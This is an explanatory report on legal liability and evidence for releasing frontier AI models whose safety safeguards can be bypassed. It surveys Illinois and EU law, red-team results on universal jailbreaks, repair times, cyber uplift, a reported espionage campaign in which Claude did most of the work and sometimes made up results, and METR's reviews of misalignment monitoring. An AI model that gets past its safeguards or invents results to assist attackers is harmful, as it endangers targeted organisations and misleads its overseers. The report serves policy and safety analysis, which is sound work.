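While these cases were moving through the courts, Illinois legislators considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444. It would have shielded a developer from liability for the worst disasters, which it called "critical harms", unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report with the model. The bill let the developer redact either document to protect security or trade secrets.

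A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore have covered a developer whose bypassed model helped terrorists make a biological weapon, but it apparently would not have covered most cyberattacks in which a criminal directed the model, however large the damage.

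A developer that knew of a bypass could also have lost its protection. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. If a company knew of a reliable universal bypass for weapons questions and released the model without any other defence, a victim could argue that it was reckless. A company that had only admitted in general terms that bypasses must exist would probably have kept its protection.

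*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI testified for the bill, while Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an uncommon standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, which are typically liable regardless of fault. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers near-total protection from liability in return for meeting weak publication requirements.

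In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had merely been silent about it. This understates OpenAI's role, since it had testified for a bill whose main effect was the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Both companies then backed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of developers' safety frameworks.

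The Senate extended SB 3444's deadlines three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it. In July Governor JB Pritzker instead signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large AI companies to adopt risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

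### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has moved towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

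Several of the directive's rules would help the victim of a known bypass. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and according to the directive's preamble, warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

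A maker may escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer that had reported the bypass in its own system card could not use this defence. It could still argue that the model was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect safeguards that no company knows how to build. European courts will have to decide whether that argument succeeds when a developer knew of a specific method and could have blocked it by delaying release a few weeks.

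The directive compensates only individuals, mainly for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The injured patient in the earlier example could claim under it, but the hospital would have to sue for its $20 million under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so the new product liability rules will not cover it unless a later update changes the model enough to count as a new product.

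## How hard the remaining bypasses are to find, fix and use

Whether a developer was careless to release a model with a known bypass depends partly on how much work it takes to get past the safeguards, how quickly the developer can fix them, and what an attacker can do in the meantime. Supporters of release think that bypasses are slow to find and quick to fix, and that attackers can do little harm before then. Opponents doubt at least one of these claims. Which side the evidence favours depends on the model and the kind of misuse.

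### What expert testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every model it has tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the bypassed models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The time testers needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for a later one. The testers could use an already public method on the earlier model but had to develop their own for the later one, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer.

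Biology is one of the best-defended areas, so this rise overstates the general improvement. Davies said the team needed about five hours to bypass one model's safeguards on biology but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours to bypass.

More capable models were not much harder to bypass. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. This supports the case for negligence liability, because a developer whose model is bypassed in 30 minutes would struggle to claim that nobody knew how to do better. But the best-defended models were bypassed too, so the results do not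 support requiring a perfect safeguard.

OpenAI reports that the universal bypass the institute found for GPT-5.5 in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in longer tasks the model carried out by itself. The testing of GPT-5.6, released in July, ran in rounds in which the institute reported bypasses and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before the institute tried again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal bypasses in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits.

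These testers had help that a criminal would lack. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' results during testing. In earlier tests of biology safeguards, OpenAI had also given them unreleased prototypes and switched off some protections so that they could study the others. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably have needed longer.

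OpenAI also searched for universal bypasses automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. It tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of them, against 83.6 percent without the bypass, so the bypass barely reduced the model's ability. The attack at first succeeded on 10 percent of tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI still thinks some universal bypasses are likely to exist for any model.

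Fixing one bypass helps a developer little if hundreds of others still work, so the number of bypasses matters as well as how hard one is to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models, using simple, publicly available techniques. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed a similar split between models.

Newer models are not reliably harder to bypass than older ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that automated attacks succeeded in 2.72 percent of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1, although the Fable 5.1 round used a different attacking model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology classifiers switched off, rarely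 refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so the other layers made up for the weak one. A developer that relied on its previous model's test results would have missed this weakness.

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

The published results differ in what the testers measured, who attacked and what counted as success.

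| Test | Result | Attackers | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute on GPT-5.5 | Six hours to a universal bypass | Government experts | Harmful answers to all the cyber requests supplied |
| Public contest on Fable 5's safeguards | No universal bypass in about 1,000 hours | Members of the public, attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks |
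| OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 percent success, then none after changes | Software | Hacking tasks solved with one known attack |
| Gray Swan on GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 percent success | A private set of test questions | Help with chemical weapons in a single attempt |

The hours in the first two rows can be misleading when compared. By the statistical rule for zero successes, 1,000 hours without a universal bypass suggest that such contestants would need at least 333 hours on average to find one, about 55 times the six hours that GPT-5.5 withstood. But the UK institute's experts got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions within a few hours, though they did not complete a bypass for long tasks. The contest's 100,000 attempts also averaged only 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries rather than sustained work on one attack.

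Success rates are also hard to compare, because they depend on the requests, the number of tries and who judges the answers. For example, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology examples and 80.6 percent of cyber ones. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so these figures do not show what share of everyday misuse the system would catch. Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of a critical bypass of Fable 5.1 does not measure how much effort a bypass takes.

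Hours of expert work also measure only how long a bypass takes to find. If finding one takes seven hours and 1,000 people then use it, that is about 25 seconds of searching per user. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said that whenever developers had improved their defences, the institute's attackers had become more sophisticated too. A seven-hour result is therefore good evidence that a developer has made casual misuse harder, but poor evidence about organised attackers who share what they find.

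### How quickly developers repair them

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly developers respond to bypasses. In the few cases with dates, repairs took days or weeks:

- SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated model refused every request in the test it had failed. OpenAI released it on 17 November.
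- Four private testing firms began work on GPT-5.6 on 3 June. OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before the launch on 9 July, so each repair took at most 36 days.
- Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report almost completely within 18 days, while Fable 5 was offline.

The GPT-5.5 case is less reassuring because OpenAI released the model without independent confirmation that its final safeguards worked. OpenAI had updated the safeguards several times after the institute found a bypass in six hours, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the institute from checking the final ones. This supports the argument for an outside judge, since a rule requiring independent confirmation would have delayed the launch until someone corrected the configuration and repeated the test.

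Most of these repairs came before release, when the developer could fix the problem without exposing the public to it. After release, attackers can use a bypass until the developer closes it. Suppose a skilled team searches without a break and needs *F* hours on average to find a new bypass, and the developer closes each one *R* hours after the team begins using it. The team then has a working bypass for this share of the time:

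*R* / (*F* + *R*)

If finding a bypass takes seven hours and repairing it takes a day, attackers have a working bypass 77 percent of the time. Cutting the repair time to one hour reduces that share to about 13 percent. If repair still takes a day but finding a bypass takes ten times as long, the share is about 26 percent. These figures favour the developer, because they assume that it notices each bypass at once and that attackers stop searching until the repair is made. In practice, the developer may notice later and attackers could keep searching. Supporters of release are right that quick repair can compensate for safeguards that experts can defeat, but repair has to be much quicker than the search. OpenAI's round-the-clock response programme for GPT-6 Astra could help if the company can test changes as quickly as it receives reports.

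### Closing one bypass or a whole class

A repair may stop only the reported method. Google doubts that quick repairs can do more, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think they sometimes can. The GPT-5.6 tests give some support to both views. OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards between rounds, and by launch it had worked to reproduce and close the specific bypasses that the institute had reported. But every round of testing turned up a new universal bypass, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

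A developer could tell whether a repair closed one instance or something broader by asking the same team to attack again. If the team needed six hours both before and after the repair, the developer probably closed one instance. If the second attack took 60 hours, the repair closed something broader. A report that the original method no longer works, such as the fall from 10 percent to zero in OpenAI's automated test, cannot show which kind of repair the developer made.

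A rule that forbids release until the developer has closed every known bypass lets the developer close each reported method and launch before testers find the next one. The rule would protect the public better if it also required a minimum period of renewed testing with no new universal bypass found.

### What repairs cost ordinary users

Stronger safeguards also stop legitimate work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its previous models. Readers cannot tell how much of that activity was harmful. The company acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users, and it let those users retry their requests on less capable models.

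Harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate classifier can interrupt many innocent people. In an invented example, suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 80 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 80 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 125 harmless for every harmful one.

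Loosening a safeguard has a downside too. In OpenAI's biology tests of the models without their outer safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3 percent of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1 percent, but the share of unsafe answers in the most severe category rose from 4.2 to 5.7 percent. OpenAI may have been right to accept that increase, since its classifiers could catch some of the unsafe answers, but a biologist and a biosecurity official might judge the tradeoff differently.

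OpenAI expected more friction at the launch of GPT-6 Astra than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its monitors might stop long-running tasks and work that did not appear to involve security. Such interruptions help justify releasing a model with a known bypass that unlocks little of value, but they are a weaker excuse for leaving open a universal bypass that could help someone attack a hospital.

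### Open-weight models

Nobody can repair or recall an open-weight model after release the way Anthropic repaired Fable 5. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one, and downloaded copies still work even if it deletes the files from its website. The AI Security Institute found that users can also cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring.

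The developer also cannot see how people use the model or ban those who misuse it. In the formula above, the repair time *R* is infinite, so an attacker who removes the safeguards has a working bypass permanently. The US government's order took Fable 5 offline within hours. A similar order against an open-weight model could stop new downloads from some sites but could not recall copies people already had.

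Developers may eventually be able to prevent models from learning harmful abilities during training. The institute has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can do this while preserving useful abilities. It is still unclear how precisely this works in practice. Leaving out instructions for making a pathogen may be feasible, but much of the knowledge that helps an attacker break into software also helps a programmer repair it.

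The case for holding back a model is therefore stronger for open weights than for hosted models. A developer that plans to publish its weights should assess the model as if it had no safeguards, because some users will run it without them. The developer cannot rely on monitoring or a promise of quick repair, but it can still justify release by showing that the unprotected model adds little to an attacker's abilities.

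### What a bypassed model adds

OpenAI's automated search and the UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 suggest that the best bypasses do little to reduce a model's capabilities. Tests of models without safeguards are therefore a reasonable guide to the capabilities a universal bypass could unlock. They would exaggerate the danger if bypasses made models less capable.

Results in cybersecurity have changed quickly. In its trends report, which covers models tested up to 2025, the institute wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In April 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

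By December the AI Security Institute had built a harder network, called Zero Energy. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

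The result shows that a successful bypass can now unlock much more than it could in April. It does not show how hard GPT-6.2 Astra is to bypass, because the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards. If a developer made bypasses five times harder to find while the harm from each one grew tenfold, its new model could be more dangerous than the old one despite its better safeguards. Developers that report only how well their safeguards resist attack leave out how much harm a successful bypass could do.

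In other tests, the results depended heavily on the target and the attacker. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, judged that GPT-5.5 gave significant help to novices and moderately skilled attackers, but its weaknesses in areas such as operational security limited its use in real attacks. OpenAI reported that in Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

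In testing by OpenAI's own experts, by contrast, Astra took 29 hours to break through a hardened browser, on a build that turned out to lack some security protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It could use up to 64 helper agents. To repeat this through the public service, an attacker would need a bypass that kept working for many hours while OpenAI monitored for misuse.

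OpenAI relies partly on this difficulty. It says that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a separate bypass for each one will usually fail. Suppose each bypass has a 90 percent chance of working and the task takes 50 exchanges. If the chances are independent, the attacker completes the task about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>). With a universal bypass that works 99.9 percent of the time, the figure is about 95 percent. This is a good reason to treat narrow bypasses less severely, but it doesn't apply to the universal ones that the institute found in GPT-5.6, because some of those kept working through long tasks.

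The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. In the AI Security Institute's studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, but more motivated novices may also have used it more. Success at a laboratory task is only one step towards making a weapon. These studies support caution about universal biological bypasses, but they don't show how many more people could use one to cause mass harm.

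### Recorded misuse

Malicious users have already bypassed safeguards outside tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, though it sometimes made up results. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, which supports the argument for monitoring, but the group had already broken into a small number of the organisations.

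Barton-Cooper and Gleave relay reports that the militant group Boko Haram was training members to bypass models' safeguards to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals had used bypasses in hacking. These reports are evidence that dangerous people see value in bypasses, but they do not establish how much the models helped or whether the same people could have got that help elsewhere.

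A count of known misuse cases would be an unreliable measure of the risk. Developers mostly learn of misuse through their monitoring, so misuse that relies on a bypass that also evades monitoring may go unreported. Counts of blocked attempts overstate the risk because they include people who would never have carried out an attack. A developer could also report many attempts either because its model is dangerous or because its monitoring is good.

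The recorded cases weaken the claim that bypasses are only a laboratory problem, but they involve far less harm than the mass harm that people who favour withholding models most fear. They support strong monitoring and quick repair more clearly than withholding every model with a known weakness.

### How the baseline drifts

When every developer measures uplift against its rivals' latest models, small increases can add up quickly. Suppose each developer may release a model if it increases the expected harm from misuse by no more than 10 percent over what is already available. If expected harm starts at 100, the first release can raise it to 110, and the next developer then measures from 110. After ten such releases, expected harm can reach about 259 (100 × 1.1<sup>10</sup>), and after 20 it can reach about 673, even though every developer has followed the rule. Poorly guarded models speed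 up this increase, because rivals can count whatever attackers get from them as already available.

In Irregular's tests, how much a model appears to improve depends on which earlier model it is compared with. A future model that solved 95 of the 226 challenges would solve nine more than GPT-6 Astra and 61 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons would be accurate, but the first would leave out most of the change since July.

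But a permanently fixed baseline would be unfair, because abilities spread for reasons that no single developer controls. A developer in 2028 should not bear responsibility for every ability attackers gained after 2025. The AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so it becomes harder over time to ensure that all such models have safeguards.

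The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability but attackers cannot yet use it cheaply. Developers could therefore measure uplift partly in time. If a bypass gives attackers an ability six months early, the people repairing hospitals' software have six months less to do it, even if the ability would have spread eventually.

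A regulator could ask developers to report uplift against the tools available on a fixed earlier date as well as those available at release, to show how much uplift the whole industry had added since that date. Developers have little reason to add up the harm that their rivals' models make possible, which supports the argument for an outside judge.

### A test that could narrow the dispute

No single published test covers finding, fixing and using a bypass. A better test would give several teams of differing skill the public's level of access to each leading model, the same tasks and the same definition of a universal bypass. The testers would record how long each team took, and would count an unsuccessful 200-hour search as "more than 200 hours", not as proof that no bypass exists.

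Developers would then repair the bypasses the teams had found, and the same teams would try again. The testers would measure how long the repairs took, how long the teams needed to find another bypass, and how many more requests from ordinary users were wrongly blocked. They could also tell some teams how an earlier bypass worked, to measure how much easier an attack becomes once somebody shares a bypass.

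To measure uplift, the testers would randomly assign people to use a bypassed model, the same model with its safeguards working, or the tools available on a fixed earlier date. Each group would attack simulated networks with active defenders, and the testers would compare how many attacks succeeded. For biology, the testers would have to replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones, so the results would be less certain.

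If moderately skilled outsiders needed months to find a bypass, developers closed it within hours, and the bypassed model added few successful attacks, the case for release would be strong. If they found one in days and then completed attacks that the other groups could not, a developer that knew of the bypass should have waited or restricted access. The results could also differ between developers, and a court could use them to judge what a careful company could achieve at the time.

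## How the same disclosure is read by critics and defenders

Nobody has yet run such a test, so outsiders judge a release largely by what the developer wrote about it. Critics and defenders often quote the same sentences to support opposite verdicts. Those sentences usually omit a fact that would settle the disagreement, so each side makes its own assumption about it.

### The Fable 5 launch post

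Anthropic announced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Later in the post, it summarised the search for universal bypasses and what it expected after release.

| What Anthropic wrote | A defender's reading | A critic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" | Many people with a reason to succeed tried and failed | A public model will attract far more than 1,000 hours of attacks |
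| The UK AI Security Institute "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window" | The company published an awkward result | The most skilled testers were getting somewhere, and Anthropic did not wait for them |
| Complete prevention is "likely impossible", so the goal is to make bypasses "sufficiently slow and costly" to catch | This is an honest and achievable aim | The company knew that somebody would get through and released the model anyway |

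A defender has to assume that the bounty hunters resembled real attackers and that Anthropic would quickly notice a working bypass. Because the government test was unfinished, a defender also has to assume that waiting a few more weeks would have made little difference. That could be true, because closing the institute's bypass might only have started the search for another. But the same reasoning makes it hard to say when any safeguards are ready, yet Anthropic wrote that these were "now robust enough for a general release".

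Critics have to assume that waiting would have led to something better than another round of testing. Their case is most persuasive if they ask only for a delay long enough for the institute to finish and for Anthropic to see what the attack unlocked. It also depends on a bypassed Fable 5 being much more dangerous than models already on sale. Anthropic gave critics some support on this point by writing that the model's abilities would be valuable to many adversaries and that it expected them to try to bypass the safeguards.

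Anthropic's stated goal is to stop bypasses "before they are used at scale", which allows some use before then. A defender can accept this for attacks that do limited damage, but even one attack on a power grid could be too many. Anthropic gave no figure for how much early misuse it considered tolerable.

Several other claims in the post are narrower than they first appear. Anthropic wrote that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks, but noted in a caption that these evaluations did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. An unnamed partner found that the model did not comply with any harmful single requests, even when testers used 30 public bypass techniques. The UK institute, using its own method, had needed only a few hours to get single answers about cyberattacks. Both results can be right, because a safeguard may resist every published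 technique and still fail against a new one.

Anthropic also wrote that it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks" of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Producing the Firefox exploit that Trajectory Labs obtained before launch looks like such a task, so the statement seems accurate only if Anthropic did not count the firm's test set-up as its production system. Anthropic described the exploit in the system card but not in the body of the launch post, which far more people would have read.

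The card runs to 319 pages. *Anthropic Fable*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, called it bloated but conceded that it was more consistent than the card for the earlier Mythos model. The post likened Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April to the showman P. T. Barnum's publicity tactics. This critic suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, while the Center for AI Safety took the company's description of the danger seriously and objected to the release for that reason. If one is right about how dangerous the model was, the other's complaint is much weaker.

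### The ASL-3 report of May 2025

Anthropic had admitted much the same thing a year earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that "no classifier is perfect". Testers had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company had "identified effective remediations" for them.

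A defender would say the bounty programme worked, because outsiders found bypasses and the company dealt with them and told the public. The defender has to assume that the fixes described as "identified" were also applied, and that they held against variations of the same bypasses. Anthropic confirmed neither in this report and referred readers to a longer one for details.

A critic would point out that Anthropic expected its first implementation "almost certainly" to be imperfect, yet concluded that it had met its own standard, which requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". This criticism depends on the remaining bypasses being good enough to help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic gave reasons to doubt this, writing that some bypasses make a model much less capable and that most of the help a weapon-maker would want takes repeated exchanges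 over a long period. But it withheld the specific threats it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts, so readers could not check whether the safeguards matched them.

People also disagreed about what Anthropic had admitted about the model. The company activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution and wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required them. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, described the release as having triggered "a capability threshold". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed a TIME article that called Opus 4 the first Anthropic model to trigger the protections. Some readers had come to treat the precaution as a finding about the model. A company that expects this has a reason to wait for certainty before adding protections, which would leave the public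 less safe.

No government ordered Opus 4 off the market. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards were imperfect barely changed between May 2025 and June 2026, but the model behind them became far better at hacking, so a bypass could do more harm. Critics who treat the sentence about impossibility as the scandal are therefore focusing on the wrong thing.

### OpenAI's testers who succeeded

OpenAI has published worse results about its own safeguards. The GPT-5.6 system card records universal bypasses in every round of the UK institute's testing.

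Defenders can say that OpenAI gave skilled attackers unusual access, repaired what they found and published the outcome. They have to assume that people without that access would need much longer to bypass the safeguards, and that the repairs made the next attack harder. Critics can say that OpenAI sold the model even though its safeguards failed every time the institute tested them. They have to assume that the next attacker will do about as well as the last tester. The institute expected more testing to find similar bypasses, which favours the critics.

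The institute was still working on its attack when Anthropic launched Fable 5, while OpenAI went through repeated rounds of testing. Anthropic reported no universal bypass and OpenAI reported several, so a reader who compared only the two companies' documents would probably conclude that Fable 5 was safer. If readers reward "none found" without asking how long anyone looked, a developer can improve its reputation by ending the test early.

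*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison, quotes OpenAI's commitment to publish information about safeguards when a model passes the High threshold. OpenAI may redact or summarise that information to protect safety or intellectual property. Redaction for safety is easy to justify, but intellectual property is a weaker reason to withhold information about a danger to other people.

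### The disclosures of late 2026

In August Anthropic disclosed a failure that few outsiders could have discovered. According to a blogger's reading of its 186-page risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of its classifiers had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic then changed its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one.

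This disclosure is probably the best recent evidence for the defenders' view of Anthropic's candour, since the company could have closed the gap and kept quiet. It is also good evidence for critics, because Anthropic had published a more favourable rating while the gap was open. Both readings can be correct, since a company can be honest and still not know enough about its own safeguards for its honesty to be useful.

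In the Fable 5.1 system card, published in September, Anthropic wrote that the new models had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released, and cited "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also stated that it had no evidence of a critical bypass. Defenders can point out that this statement, unlike the company's looser claims in June, refers to a draft scale that anyone can read. But it would still be true if testers had found ten bypasses of high severity, the level below critical.

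The clearest account of a repair in this period came from a tester, SecureBio, whose dated record of OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra included a retest. Critics might still think the eleven days between the fix and the release were too short, but they can see from the record that someone checked the fix.

### When there is little to quote

Critics can quote Anthropic and OpenAI against themselves because those companies have published so much. A developer that publishes little gives critics little to quote. DeepSeek, for example, had reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model by early 2025. A sympathetic reader could suppose that the company saw little point in describing safeguards that users of an open-weight model can remove, and a critic could suppose that it never tested the model, but neither interpretation attracts press coverage.

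Leaving out a test result does not currently count against a developer as it should in theory, because omissions do not stand out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. If omissions stood out and customers assumed the worst about them, every developer with a tolerable result would publish it, and only those with the worst results would stay silent.

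The same study found large differences in what the leading companies documented. OpenAI's GPT-5 documents had the most extensive safety evaluations, including work by several outside testing groups. Meta's Llama 4 documents covered the model's environmental footprint and its behaviour after further training. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, but that focus does not show that the model performs well on either. FAR.AI later found that the newer Grok 4.5 could be bypassed with few resources.

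Outside tests reduce the advantage of silence, because they also cover developers that publish nothing. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI defines a minimum standard, which requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a designated set of easily available bypasses in weapons and cybersecurity. Several frontier models do not meet it. Critics can cite a failure even when the company has published nothing damaging for them to quote, and a candid company that passes can point to the result, which is a better defence than its candour.

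### METR's review of the August risk report

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a review that critics and defenders could both use. The review covered misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. It did not assess misuse by people who bypass safeguards, so it isn't evidence about how good Fable 5's classifiers were. But it shows how an outsider can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting much of the company's argument for it.

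Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It bases this on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

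METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples left out of the public version, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

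A defender can truthfully report that METR agreed with Anthropic, and a critic that METR found the evidence inadequate. The difference matters most for the next model. Controls that keep the risk low may still do so when the company releases a more capable model, but if the risk is low because the model is too weak, each improvement in the model weakens that reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions. The published criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it, but readers cannot know how many unfavourable reviews a company with a veto might prevent.

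METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about models that speed up research and development. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

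METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that redactions existed, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, though the public still had to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

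Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR did criticise three of Anthropic's arguments, which is evidence that it does not merely endorse the company's claims. But this does not answer the point about authority, because METR could not have stopped a release.

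A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies do not usually make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, so auditors often have nothing definite to verify. This is a serious difficulty for misalignment, because nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. Bypasses are easier to verify, because a tester either gets the forbidden help or does not.

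### What CAISS could check

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, studied the Fable 5 documents while the model was offline. Researchers led by Michael Riegler compared the model's system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how far readers could check the companies' claims but did not test the models.

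Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, private evaluation methods, very large amounts of computing, or settings the company does not offer to the public. CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than those companies about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the presence of test material in training data, which can inflate scores.

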